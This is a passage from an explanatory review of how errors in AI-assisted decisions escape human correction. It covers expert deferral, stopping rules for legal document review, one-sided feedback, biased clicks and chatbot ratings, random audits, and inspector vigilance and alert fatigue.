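Asking about every case outside the known regions prevents wrong guesses, but in a high-dimensional space it means asking almost every time. Réveillard and colleagues therefore also tested a version that guesses when a case is much closer to the known examples of one class than to those of any other. On the Quora questions, this version had the lowest total cost of the four methods compared, and it did best when set to guess quite freely. The researchers have not proved a limit on its cost.

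Experts may also have a queue of cases waiting. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the answer arrives only when an expert gets to the case, and the point at which asking becomes worthwhile depends on the length of the queue. The software sorts cases into a fixed number of levels by the model's stated confidence and learns how accurate the model is at each level. Estimating the accuracy at ten levels takes far fewer answers than learning the boundaries between classes, but it works only if the model's confidence is related to its accuracy.

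### Finding nearly everything in legal archives

Lawyers have dealt with these questions for decades, because a lawsuit can require them to find nearly all the relevant documents in a huge archive. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested whether lawyers could tell when they had found enough. The test used an archive of just under 40,000 documents for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and paralegals searched for the documents by keyword. They revised each search until the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

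The 40 searches that Blair and Maron measured found an average of 20% of the relevant documents. The lawyers saw only the documents the searches returned, and 79% of those were relevant, so they had little reason to suspect that most of the relevant documents were missing.

To estimate how many relevant documents the searches had missed, Blair and Maron took random samples from the parts of the archive where they expected to find some. Sampling the whole archive was impractical because, for most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant. The lawyers judged the sampled documents without knowing that they came from outside their search results. The unsampled parts may also have contained relevant documents, so the searches may have found less than 20% of the relevant documents on average.

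Many reviews now use continuous active learning, a form of relevance feedback that goes on until the review ends. The version in Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, works like this:

1. The reviewer provides one relevant document or a description of what to look for.
2. The software adds 100 random documents, assumes for the moment that they are irrelevant, and trains a classifier.
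3. The reviewer judges the documents with the highest scores, at first only one at a time.
4. The software adds these judgements to the training data, replaces the 100 random documents and trains the classifier again.
5. It increases the batch size by about a tenth and repeats the process.

The software shows the most promising documents instead of the ones it is least certain about. Cormack and Grossman cite an earlier comparison in which uncertain documents were generally better for training when relevant ones were common, and promising documents worked well when relevant ones were rare. Someone has to read the promising documents anyway, so judging them adds no work.

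The method still takes thousands of judgements. In four test searches, reaching 75% recall required reading between 6,000 and 11,000 documents.

### Two thousand judgements against a language model

A related method can train a classifier on a fixed number of judgements and then let it sort the remaining documents alone. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, tested it on 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. The classifier learned from a weighted sample of 2,000 judgements by junior lawyers. It did about as well as aiR, a commercial generative AI review tool that used a specialist's written instructions. Cormack and Grossman developed the method they favour, and they tested only one case, with one set of instructions for aiR.

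To estimate recall, a subject expert judged a separate random sample of 1,000 documents. Only 73 were relevant, so the estimates are imprecise. Estimated recall for aiR was 88%, with a 95% confidence interval from 78% to 94%.

The junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those the junior lawyers considered relevant. Cormack and Grossman measured agreement by dividing the number of documents both sides considered relevant by the number at least one side considered relevant.

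| Compared with the expert | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Junior lawyers | 0.322 |
| Classifier trained on their judgements | 0.361 |
| aiR, including marginal documents | 0.275 |
| aiR, excluding marginal documents | 0.421 |

The classifier agreed with the expert slightly more than the people who labelled its training data did. Training may have averaged out some of their random mistakes, though with 73 relevant documents the difference could also be chance. Even one expert doesn't provide a fixed standard. In an earlier study, a state archivist judged the same documents twice, and agreement between the two rounds ranged from 0.60 to 0.81.

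### Knowing when to stop

Reviewers can check for relevant documents they have missed by sampling the documents they are about to discard. Elusion is the share of these documents that are relevant. In the simplest elusion test, reviewers can stop if a random sample contains no relevant documents.

Many relevant documents may remain unread even when a sample of the unread documents contains none. Suppose reviewers have found 500 relevant documents and left 100,000 unread. If they sample 300 of the unread documents and find nothing relevant, then by the rule of three, elusion (the share of unread documents that are relevant) could still be as high as 1%, or 1,000 documents. The review may therefore have found only a third of the relevant documents. If they sampled 2,399 and found nothing relevant, the limit would be about 125 missed documents, and recall would be at least 80%.

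The number 2,399 has a history in legal practice, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces it to the sample size needed to estimate elusion with 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error. This margin is large here, because 2% of 100,000 documents is 2,000, four times as many as the reviewers in the example found. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises people in the industry for implying that such a margin also applies to recall.

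Repeating the test until the pile passes makes the test less reliable. If a sample contains a relevant document, reviewers often use the sample as training data, continue the review and test again later. A pile with 1% relevant documents has a 5% chance of passing a single test of 300 documents. If the pile doesn't improve between tests, it has a 22% chance of passing at least one of five.

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, avoid this problem by drawing the random sample at the start and fixing then how many of its relevant documents the review has to find before it stops. For 95% confidence in a recall of at least 80%, the review has to find all 14 relevant documents in a sample that contains 14, 45 in a sample that contains 50, or 380 in a sample that contains 457. If one document in 1,000 is relevant, drawing a random sample with 14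 relevant documents takes about 14,000 judgements.

Using the smallest sample often raises the total cost of the review, because the last of the sample's 14 relevant documents may rank very low and the review has to continue until someone reaches it. In simulations by Lewis and colleagues, the most expensive of 100 reviews on one topic cost 14 times as much when the sample had 14 relevant documents as when it had 30.

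Newer stopping rules give people more control over this trade-off. *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (2025) trains one model that works for several recall targets and lets the user choose between finding more documents and reading fewer.

High recall may also be unnecessary. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, studied reviews of research on medical tests that aim to answer questions such as whether a test detects at least 75% of cases. Their rule combines the results found so far and stops when the 95% confidence interval lies entirely above or below the threshold. They compared it with existing rules on 135 sets of studies, counting agreement when a rule led to the same answer as all the evidence.

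| Stopping rule | Reading saved, false positive rate | Agreement | Reading saved, sensitivity | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The interval clears the threshold | 85.3% | 97.0% | 74.1% | 92.6% |
| New finds become much rarer | 74.7% | 99.3% | 74.7% | 98.1% |
| Estimated recall reaches 70% | 60.0% | 100% | 60.0% | 100% |

The new rule saved the most reading on questions about false positives, although it had found only 31% of the relevant studies when it stopped. For sensitivity, the share of cases that a test detects, the older rule of stopping when new finds become rare saved slightly more reading and led to the wrong answer less often. The new rule was better at detecting when the evidence was too weak to justify stopping.

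*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) also takes into account how serious a wrong decision would be. The same reasoning applies to a factory that wants to know whether its camera misses more than 5% of defects. If the camera missed three of ten defects found in random checks, its miss rate is almost certainly above 5%. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes at least 59 defects with no misses. At one defect per 100 brackets, the factory would need about 1,000 random judgements to reject a bad camera and about 5,900 to approve a good one.

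## Which errors never reach the people who could correct them?

Some errors escape correction because the system never shows them to anyone, and others because the people who see them don't respond. When an inspection camera on a production line passes a cracked bracket, no inspector sees it. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the user may close the window without rating it. Developers can measure and partly undo the system's filtering because they control which cases it shows people, but they can't make users respond.

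### Feedback from one side of the threshold

Because the inspector judges only flagged brackets, missed defects never lead to a correction. Researchers call this one-sided feedback, or the apple tasting problem, after an example that Helmbold and colleagues published in 1992. In the example, a worker in a packing plant is learning to recognise bad apples by sight. The worker can check an apple only by biting into it, and then nobody can sell it.

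Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, attach costs to this choice. Inspecting a good item costs 1, inspecting a bad one costs a, and letting a bad one through costs b. If p is the chance that an item is bad, inspecting it is cheaper on average when

p > 1 / (1 + b − a)

With a = 1 and b = 20, the software should send every item with a risk above 5% to an inspector. But it has only estimates of the risk, and an estimate that is wrongly below 5% can persist because the items aren't inspected. Suppose the software estimates the risk for brackets with a certain scratch at 8% when the true risk is 1%. Inspectors find nearly all of these brackets sound, and the estimate falls. If it estimates the risk at 1% when the true risk is 8%, nobody inspects the brackets and the estimate doesn't change.

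The solution is to inspect some items that look fine. Grant and Leslie do this with Thompson sampling. For each item, the software picks one set of risk estimates at random from all those that fit the evidence so far, favouring the ones that fit best, and acts as if it were true. Where there is little evidence, the estimates vary widely, so some exceed 5% and lead to an inspection. They prove that the extra cost, compared with knowing the true risks from the start, grows at most in proportion to √(dT log T) for T items with d measured features, so the extra cost per item shrinks towards zero as T grows. The proof assumes that the link between an item's features and its risk never changes, but a new supplier or a worn tool would change it.

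Recording unchecked items as sound is also a mistake. The learner in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) records a star for such items instead of a label. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) treats cases without a confirmed fraud as unlabelled. If p is the true rate of fraud and η is the share of it that goes unrecorded, the recorded rate is (1 − η)p. A recorded rate of 2% could mean that 2% of cases are fraudulent and auditors confirmed them all, or that 4% are fraudulent and auditors confirmed half. The fraud model assumes that η is the same for every case. This is unlikely on the bracket line, since a camera will miss hairline cracks more often than large dents.

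### An empty screen

Search-and-rescue teams use software to find missing people in drone images. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three of these programs, each with a different design, on two collections of clear daylight images, then artificially darkened the images.

| Loss of exposure | Light remaining | Recall, high-altitude images | Recall, lower-altitude images |
|---|---|---|---|
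| None | 100% | 0.745–0.792 | 0.879–0.891 |
| 1.60 stops | 33% | 0–0.451 | 0.184–0.419 |
| 2.94 stops | 13% | 0–0.110 | 0.007–0.077 |
| 4.47 stops | 4.5% | 0 | 0 |

The darkest level corresponds to dim dusk. Lowering the decision threshold would not have helped the detectors much at that level, because a measure that covers all thresholds was also close to zero. On 300 real night images, one of the detectors found two of 759 people. Those images show lit city streets, which differ from the training images in more than darkness, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not run a daytime comparison to separate the effects.

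An operator can reject a box that the software has drawn around a rock. When the software misses something in a dark image, it draws no box, so the operator has nothing to reject and the screen looks the same as if the ground were empty. Any operator would notice the errors caused by glare on water, which raised one detector's false alarms from 33 to 655 in the lower-altitude images. If corrections came only from operators' objections, there would be hundreds about glare but none about what the software missed at dusk.

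Training the detectors on moderately darkened images raised recall at the darkest level to between 0.06 and 0.19. On the real night images, the retrained detector found four people instead of two. Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest that the drone can measure the light, and the team can stop relying on the detector when there is too little. This safeguard needs no judgements from the operator.

### Missed cases differ from the ones people see

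The errors that reviewers miss can differ from the ones they catch. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) describes a language model that labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. The model missed 55% of the remote jobs but wrongly labelled fewer than 1% of on-site jobs as remote, so someone who checked only the jobs it flagged as remote would have been satisfied with its labels.

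The missed jobs paid about 8% more than comparable remote jobs that the model caught. The model tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and miss long ones that mentioned it once, and better-paid jobs have longer postings. A researcher using the model's labels would estimate that remote jobs pay about 9% more than similar on-site jobs, while the corrected figure is about 15%. Farahat then kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, and about two thirds of the error disappeared. So knowing how many cases a system misses is not enough to correct for them.

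Missed cases can also disappear from the tests that developers use to measure progress. For MS MARCO, a large collection of questions and passages for training and testing search systems, assessors usually saw the top ten passages from a single system and marked any that answered the question. If none did, the question was unusable for ranking tests, which removed 38% of the training questions and 45% of those in the development set.

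Gupta and MacAvaney (2022), in *On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO*, took 50 well-formed questions from the discarded ones and searched the same collection with four other ranking methods. For 35 of them, at least one method placed an answer in its top ten. Requests for a description were also discarded more often than questions about places (47% compared with 28%). The questions left for testing search systems are mostly ones that an earlier system could already answer. A held-out set for the bracket camera would have the same weakness if it contained only defects that the camera had flagged.

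### What a missing click means

A search engine shows its users a whole list of results, but they rarely look at all of it. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, describe a click as the outcome of two steps:

chance of a click = chance that the user looks at that position × chance of clicking after looking

In the simplest model of clicking, people click on every relevant result they look at. A click then means the user saw the result and found it relevant, but a missing click could mean either that the result was irrelevant or that the user never saw it. This distortion is called position bias, and a system that treats every missing click as a rejection will keep giving low ranks to results it has already ranked low.

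To measure the bias, Joachims and colleagues ran an experiment on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, the software swapped the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21. Since this put the same kind of result in different positions, the difference in clicks showed how much position mattered. Users looked at the lowest positions about 12% as often as at the top.

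The correction divides each click by the chance that the user looked at that position. Twelve clicks where that chance is 0.12 then count as much as 100 clicks at the top. This is called inverse-probability weighting, and it gives more weight to observations that were less likely to be made. The threshold method with random checks weights the missed items it finds in the same way.

In simulations, giving the uncorrected method five times as many clicks did not improve it, because the extra clicks had the same bias. The weighted method kept improving as clicks were added, but with few clicks it did worse than the uncorrected one, because a single click far down the list can have a very large weight. On the live search engine, a ranking learned from about 7,200 weighted clicks beat the existing hand-tuned one.

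*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) spells out the assumptions that the correction depends on. Whether people look at a result must depend only on its position, and whether they click after looking must depend only on its relevance. The first assumption fails if an eye-catching result draws attention further down the page, and the second fails if people click on the top result because they trust the search engine. Every relevant result also needs some chance of being seen, because a document on a page that nobody opens gets no clicks to weight.

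### Corrections change the next round of evidence

Once a search engine has learned from clicks, it shows a different list, which produces different clicks. If document A always appears first and document B always second, nobody can tell from the clicks whether A gets more of them because it is better or because it is listed first. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows that software can separate the two effects only if documents sometimes change places or similar documents appear at different positions.

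Earlier studies found that models trained on clicks from a good ranking performed worse than models trained on clicks from a random one. Hager and colleagues conclude that the ranking that produced the clicks does no harm if documents appear in enough different positions and the model describes users' behaviour correctly. If the description is wrong, that ranking can make the resulting errors larger, and in simulations for a short version of *Unidentified and Confounded?*, the errors grew as the rankings became less random. A company that always shows its best ranking therefore collects poorer evidence for improving it.

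If the inspector on the bracket line wrongly presses "fine" on a cracked bracket, that verdict adds the crack to the memory bank. Brackets with the same crack then no longer reach the tray, where someone might have noticed the mistake. If the inspector wrongly presses "defect" on a sound bracket, similar brackets keep reaching the tray, so the inspector has more chances to judge them correctly. Over time, wrong "fine" verdicts will accumulate among the corrections that nobody challenges.

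*Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with the written instructions that an AI agent receives in every session. Reviewers can see from transcripts whether an instruction was relevant, whether the agent followed it and whether it did harm. After someone deletes the instruction, reviewers can only notice occasions when it might have applied, so they can estimate how often the agent needs it but not how much it would have helped.

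### People choose what to rate

Even when people see everything, they choose what to respond to. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) studied this among users of Yahoo's internet radio service in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*. Each participant rated ten songs picked at random from a set of 1,000. The researchers compared these ratings with those the same people had earlier chosen to give.

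Ratings of four or five stars were many times rarer for the random songs than for songs the participants had chosen to rate. When someone had rated the same song both ways, the two ratings mostly agreed, so the participants had not simply become stricter. When asked about their habits, 94% said they very often rate songs they love, 78% songs they hate, and 37% songs they feel neutral about. The radio had also been playing music to suit their tastes, so the difference comes from both the radio's choice of what to play and the participants' choice of what to rate.

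Selection made the songs on the radio service look better than they were, but it may make chatbots look worse than they are if people are more likely to respond when something has gone wrong.

### The same ratings fit many levels of quality

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and 80% of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users leave a rating 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 10% of the time. The 8,000 satisfied users give 80 thumbs-up, and the 2,000 dissatisfied users give 200 thumbs-down. The dashboard shows 80 positive ratings out of 280, or about 29% approval.

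A much worse chatbot could produce the same dashboard:

| True quality | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 80 | 200 |
| 40% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 80 | 200 |
| 80% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 80 | 200 |
| 95% | 0.84% | 40.0% | 80 | 200 |

Let q be the true quality, r₊ the response rate of satisfied users and r₋ that of dissatisfied users. The ratings provide two equations:

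- q × r₊ = 80/10,000 = 0.8%
- (1 − q) × r₋ = 200/10,000 = 2%

Two equations can't determine three unknowns. Any quality between 0.8% and 98% fits if the response rates are suitable. Statisticians call this an identification problem. A million answers would make the two percentages more precise but would not add a third equation. Reporting 29% as the quality assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond, as in the first row of the table.

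Dividing one equation by the other shows what is missing:

q / (1 − q) = (80/200) × (r₋/r₊)

Only the ratio of the response rates matters. The quality is 67% if dissatisfied users are five times as likely to respond as satisfied users, 80% if they are ten times as likely, and 89% if they are twenty times as likely.

### Weighting the ratings

Inverse-probability weighting works for ratings as well as for clicks. If yᵢ is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and pᵢ is the chance that this user would respond, the estimated quality is

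sum of (yᵢ / pᵢ) / sum of (1 / pᵢ)

In the example, each thumbs-up counts as 1/0.01 = 100 users and each thumbs-down as 1/0.10 = 10. The estimate is 8,000/(8,000 + 2,000), or 80%, which is correct. But if someone assumes response rates of 2% and 3.3%, the same formula gives 4,000/(4,000 + 6,000), or 40%. The weights add up to 10,000 users either way, so the total can't be used to tell which assumed rates are wrong.

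Joachims and colleagues could measure the chance that users looked at a search result because the software could reorder the results. By contrast, developers can't make a satisfied user dissatisfied to see how the response rate changes. They can ask a random sample of users for ratings, which removes bias in who gets asked, but the people who ignore the request may still differ from those who answer.

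Another remedy is to group conversations by topic. Suppose half of 10,000 conversations are about coding and half are about travel. Coding answers are good 90% of the time and 1% of users rate them, while travel answers are good 70% of the time and 10% of users rate them. The raw average is 395 positive ratings out of 550, or 72%, because most of the ratings are for travel answers. Weighting each topic by its share of conversations gives the correct 80%.

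Grouping ratings by topic works only if satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic are equally likely to respond. If 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users responded in both topics, grouping would correct for the number of ratings per topic, but complaints would still be overrepresented in each.

### A test with simulated users

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tried to supply the missing information as prior knowledge. They took 20,000 chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored and counted scores of at least 7 out of 10 as good, which gave a true quality of 62.5%. They then sorted the answers into topics, dropped the half that fitted none, and simulated users who responded more often when dissatisfied. The difference in response rates varied between topics, up to a set maximum.

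Their best method started by assuming that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond, but it allowed both figures to vary. It assumed nothing specific about the quality. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

| Largest ratio of response rates | Raw average | Weighted by topic | With prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
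| 3 to 1 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 to 1 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 to 1 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

With prior knowledge, the estimate was off by 4 to 13 points. At a ratio of 10 to 1, four statistical models without that knowledge were off by 22 to 33 points. The paper's abstract gives the error of the raw average as 25 to 43 points, but its results include errors as low as 2.5 points. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the prior knowledge made the estimate worse than the raw average, because it corrected for a difference in response rates that did not exist.

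The test also favoured the method, because the assumed 7% response rate for satisfied users was the exact middle of the range the simulation drew from (2% to 12%). Always guessing 50%, without using the ratings, would have been wrong by 12.5 points at every setting, about the same as the method's two worst results. The method's 95% interval did reflect its uncertainty. It contained the true quality in all 50 repetitions at 10 to 1, but was typically about 40 points wide.

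For a new product, Morandi and Viswanathan recommend taking the assumptions from the dashboard. They double the share of answers with a thumbs-up to get the response rate of satisfied users, and divide thumbs-down by thumbs-up to get the ratio. In the worked example, this gives 1.6% and 2.5, and the two equations then give a quality of 50%, although the true figure is 80%. Any other counts would also give 50%, because doubling the thumbs-up share assumes that half the answers are good. Morandi and Viswanathan say the method isn't circular because they let the assumptions vary widely, but this doesn't correct the estimate, since the overall counts fit 50% perfectly and give no reason to revise it.

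As evidence that the problem matters in practice, they cite a real chatbot from a 2025 publication that Morandi co-wrote. The chatbot's ratings suggested a quality of 34%, but the publication put the true figure at 83%. The publication's core method, which adjusts for topics but not for satisfaction, missed by 26 points in the new simulation. If the 83% came from that method, it is an estimate that still needs checking against independent judgements.

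### What only a random audit can add

Giving some judgements more weight can't supply the ones that nobody made. A random audit can, because every case has a known chance of selection and someone judges each case selected. If reviewers judged 200 random answers from the chatbot in the worked example and found 160 good, they would estimate its quality at 80%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points. That would rule out a quality of 40%, which no number of voluntary ratings could do.

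The audit also makes the voluntary ratings more useful. Once developers know that about 8,000 of the 10,000 answers were good, they can calculate that about 1% of satisfied users responded (80 of 8,000) and about 10% of dissatisfied users did (200 of 2,000). They can use these rates to weight later ratings until users' habits change, which they could detect only with another audit. This method assumes that reviewers and users agree on which answers are good. If users are happy with answers that reviewers know to be false, the number of good answers won't match the number of satisfied users, and the rates will be wrong.

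The chance of selection can vary between cases. Farahat recommends reading both flagged and unflagged postings, with extra effort where misses are most likely. Suppose that, on the bracket line, 15 of the 20 missed defects are among the 975 passed brackets with the highest scores. An inspector who examined 400 of those 975 would expect to find about six defects, compared with fewer than one among 400 drawn from all passed brackets.

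The inspector still has to examine some of the low-scoring brackets, since they may have a kind of defect that the camera cannot detect. If the inspector samples only a few of them, one defective bracket may represent dozens in the estimate, making it uncertain. In Farahat's audit, a single reading could represent 300 postings.

A sample with extra cases from the suspicious group has a higher share of defects than the factory's output as a whole, so the factory has to weight the results or keep a separate sample to measure how common defects are. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) recommends a separate monitoring set in which errors are as frequent as in real use.

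An audit also fails if the auditor can't see the error. Vinaykumar and Kamasani knew where the people were in their darkened images because they had the original daylight versions. A rescue team that audited its night flights using only the same dark images might also miss the people the AI missed, so it would need other evidence, such as thermal camera footage.

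## How do fatigue, rare errors and trust in the machine change the judgements?

An inspector who can see a crack may still press "fine" on a cracked bracket. The inspector may have been watching for hours, or may have dismissed so many harmless alarms that they barely look at the next one. Real defects may be so rare that the inspector no longer expects them, or the camera may have given the part a low score that the inspector accepted. All four causes leave the same entry in the log, a defective part marked "fine", but they need different remedies. A break can help a tired inspector but does little for one who trusts the camera too much.

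### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s, separately measures how well a judge can tell defective parts from sound ones and how much evidence the judge wants before pressing "defect". A count of missed defects doesn't distinguish between the two.

The theory assumes that every part makes an impression on the judge, and that the strength of this impression varies. For sound parts, the strength follows a bell curve with an average of 0. For defective parts, it follows a bell curve of the same shape with a higher average. The judge's sensitivity is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The judge presses "defect" whenever the impression exceeds a limit called the criterion, which works like the camera's decision threshold. A neutral criterion lies halfway between the two averages.

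| Judge | Sensitivity | Criterion | Defects caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | Halfway | 84% | 16% |
| Stricter | 2 | Higher by 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Less sensitive | 1 | Halfway | 69% | 31% |

A false alarm here is a sound part that the judge calls defective. A judge with a stricter criterion needs more evidence before objecting, and so misses more defects.

Researchers can calculate both quantities from the two percentages. The function z turns a percentage into a distance from the centre of a bell curve, so z(84%) is 1, z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is −1.

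- sensitivity = z(defects caught) − z(false alarms)
- criterion = −½ × [z(defects caught) + z(false alarms)]

The neutral judge has a sensitivity of 1 − (−1) = 2 and a criterion of 0. The stricter judge has a sensitivity of 0 − (−2) = 2 and a criterion of 1.

An inspector's sensitivity and strictness can't be worked out from the catch rate alone. A fall in the catch rate from 84% to 69% could mean that the inspector has lost half their sensitivity, in which case false alarms rise to 31%, or that they have become stricter about what they flag by half a standard deviation, in which case false alarms fall to 7%.

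### Hours of watching

In the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. The longer they watched, the more often they missed the signals, according to *Workload Transition*, a report from the US National Academies. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that the aim was to find the best length for a radar operator's shift.

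Mackworth had people watch a six-inch pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps, one per second. About 12 times in half an hour it jumped two steps at once, and the watcher had to press a key. In two-hour sessions, the watchers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and their performance declined little after that. A telephone call partway through a session restored their performance for a while, so they had not lost the ability to see the jumps.

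Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace how researchers since the early 1960s have explained it as a loss of sensitivity, a stricter criterion, or both. The dispute is hard to settle because watchers in these experiments raise very few false alarms. Suppose a watcher with a sensitivity of 4 catches 84% of the signals and raises a false alarm on one non-signal in 740. A period with 200 non-signals will usually contain no false alarms. An hour later, the watcher's criterion is stricter by 1, and the watcher catches 50% of the signals, again without a false alarm.

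Since z(0%) is minus infinity, researchers often replace a count of zero with half a false alarm, which here gives a rate of 0.25%. The formula then gives a sensitivity of 3.8 at first and 2.8 an hour later, although the true sensitivity was 4 throughout. *Beyond detection rate* criticises vigilance research for relying on the detection rate alone, which hides changes in the criterion. The example shows that adding false alarms to the analysis helps only if the task produces enough of them to estimate their rate.

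An inspector who handles every flagged bracket is also busier than someone watching a pointer, so Mackworth's figures may not apply to the inspector's work. They apply better to someone monitoring an AI system that rarely needs intervention, such as a robot's operator waiting for a fold to go wrong.

Tiredness might also push people towards the decision that takes the least effort, an idea known as decision fatigue. The best-known evidence comes from a 2011 study by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso of 1,112 Israeli parole rulings by eight judges. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a meal break.

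Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected in the same year that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who rarely get parole, tended to come last before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they controlled for legal representation. Andreas Glöckner later showed with simulations that judges could produce part of the decline just by not starting a long case shortly before a break, because favourable rulings take longer.

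These rulings can't settle the question, since nobody assigned the cases to times at random. A factory's log has the same weakness. If a cutting tool wears down during the shift, the last brackets of the day differ from the first, and a change in the inspector's verdicts may have nothing to do with fatigue.

### When errors are rare

Even when people aren't tired, they miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures, loosely modelled on airport X-rays, for a particular kind of object. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that this happened because people needed more evidence before reporting a target, not because they became worse at distinguishing pictures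 with a target from pictures without one.

Fleck and Mitroff suggested in 2007 that many of these misses happened because people who repeatedly answer "nothing there" start to press the key too early. When they let volunteers take back their previous answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. Wolfe's group then showed that in harder searches the extra misses persisted even when people could correct themselves. So an undo button would recover some of the missed defects, but probably not those that are hard to see.

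A stricter criterion need not be a sign of carelessness. The judge who makes the fewest mistakes overall places the criterion at

sensitivity/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p] / sensitivity

where p is the share of parts that are defective. The rarer the defects, the more of the judge's possible mistakes are false alarms, and the more a high criterion pays off. The table applies the formula to an inspector with a sensitivity of 2.

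| Where the inspector is looking | Share defective | Defects caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix | 50% | 84% | 16% |
| The tray of flagged brackets | 32% | 73% | 8% |
| Many false alarms in the tray | 5% | 32% | 0.7% |
| All brackets | 1% | 10% | 0.05% |
| Brackets that the camera passed | 0.2% | 2% | 0.002% |

When 5% of parts are defective, this inspector makes about 41 mistakes per 1,000 parts, compared with 159 for an inspector with a neutral criterion, but misses two thirds of the defects. A neutral criterion would be best if each missed defect were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. People probably don't calculate this, and how far they shift depends on the task. But an inspector who tries to be right as often as possible has good reason to let rare defects through.

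This is a serious problem for random audits of the passed brackets, where defects are rarest. An inspector who examines 4,875 of them will find the expected ten defects only by noticing every one. At the 30% miss rate that Wolfe and colleagues found at a prevalence of 1%, the inspector would find seven. Defects here are five times rarer than that, so the inspector may miss even more. If corrections then reduce the camera's misses, defects among the passed brackets will become rarer and the next audit harder.

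When AI sorts cases, it also changes what people expect to find. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the concern that, when software sorts mammograms by risk, a radiologist who reads a list with an unusually high share of cancers may unconsciously shift to a different criterion. The benchmarks for radiologists come from ordinary lists.

### Repeated prompts

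Hospitals have used software that interrupts staff for decades. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly, for example, an alert appears, which the doctor can follow or override. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not yet passed peer review, covers 44 studies of such alerts. It reports an average override rate of 79.8%, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

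High override rates like these can come from alert fatigue or from careful doctors using bad software. Many people see them as evidence of fatigue, in which too many irrelevant alerts lead people to dismiss the relevant ones as well. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians overlook the true ones. But if nine alerts in ten are irrelevant, a doctor who judges every alert correctly will also override 90% of them.

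The important question is how many overrides were wrong, and estimates vary widely. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. An earlier review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), found that between 29.4% and 100% of overrides were appropriate. Experts who assessed the same overrides mostly agreed, so the spread probably comes from differences between hospitals, alerts and standards of assessment.

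In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) searched 22 systematic reviews for a measurable definition of alert fatigue. They found only one, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. They also explain how to tell habit from misjudgement. A doctor who has stopped reading alerts will override every type about equally often. In one study they cite, doctors wrongly overrode drug-interaction alerts more often than other types, although these were not the alerts they overrode most often overall. Those doctors may well have read the alerts and underestimated the danger, in which case showing fewer alerts would not help.

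Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, but nobody has validated this measure yet. The evidence that more alerts cause more fatigue is thin. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) cites a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who got fewer than ten. But the nurses assessed their own vigilance, and wards with more alerts may differ in other ways.

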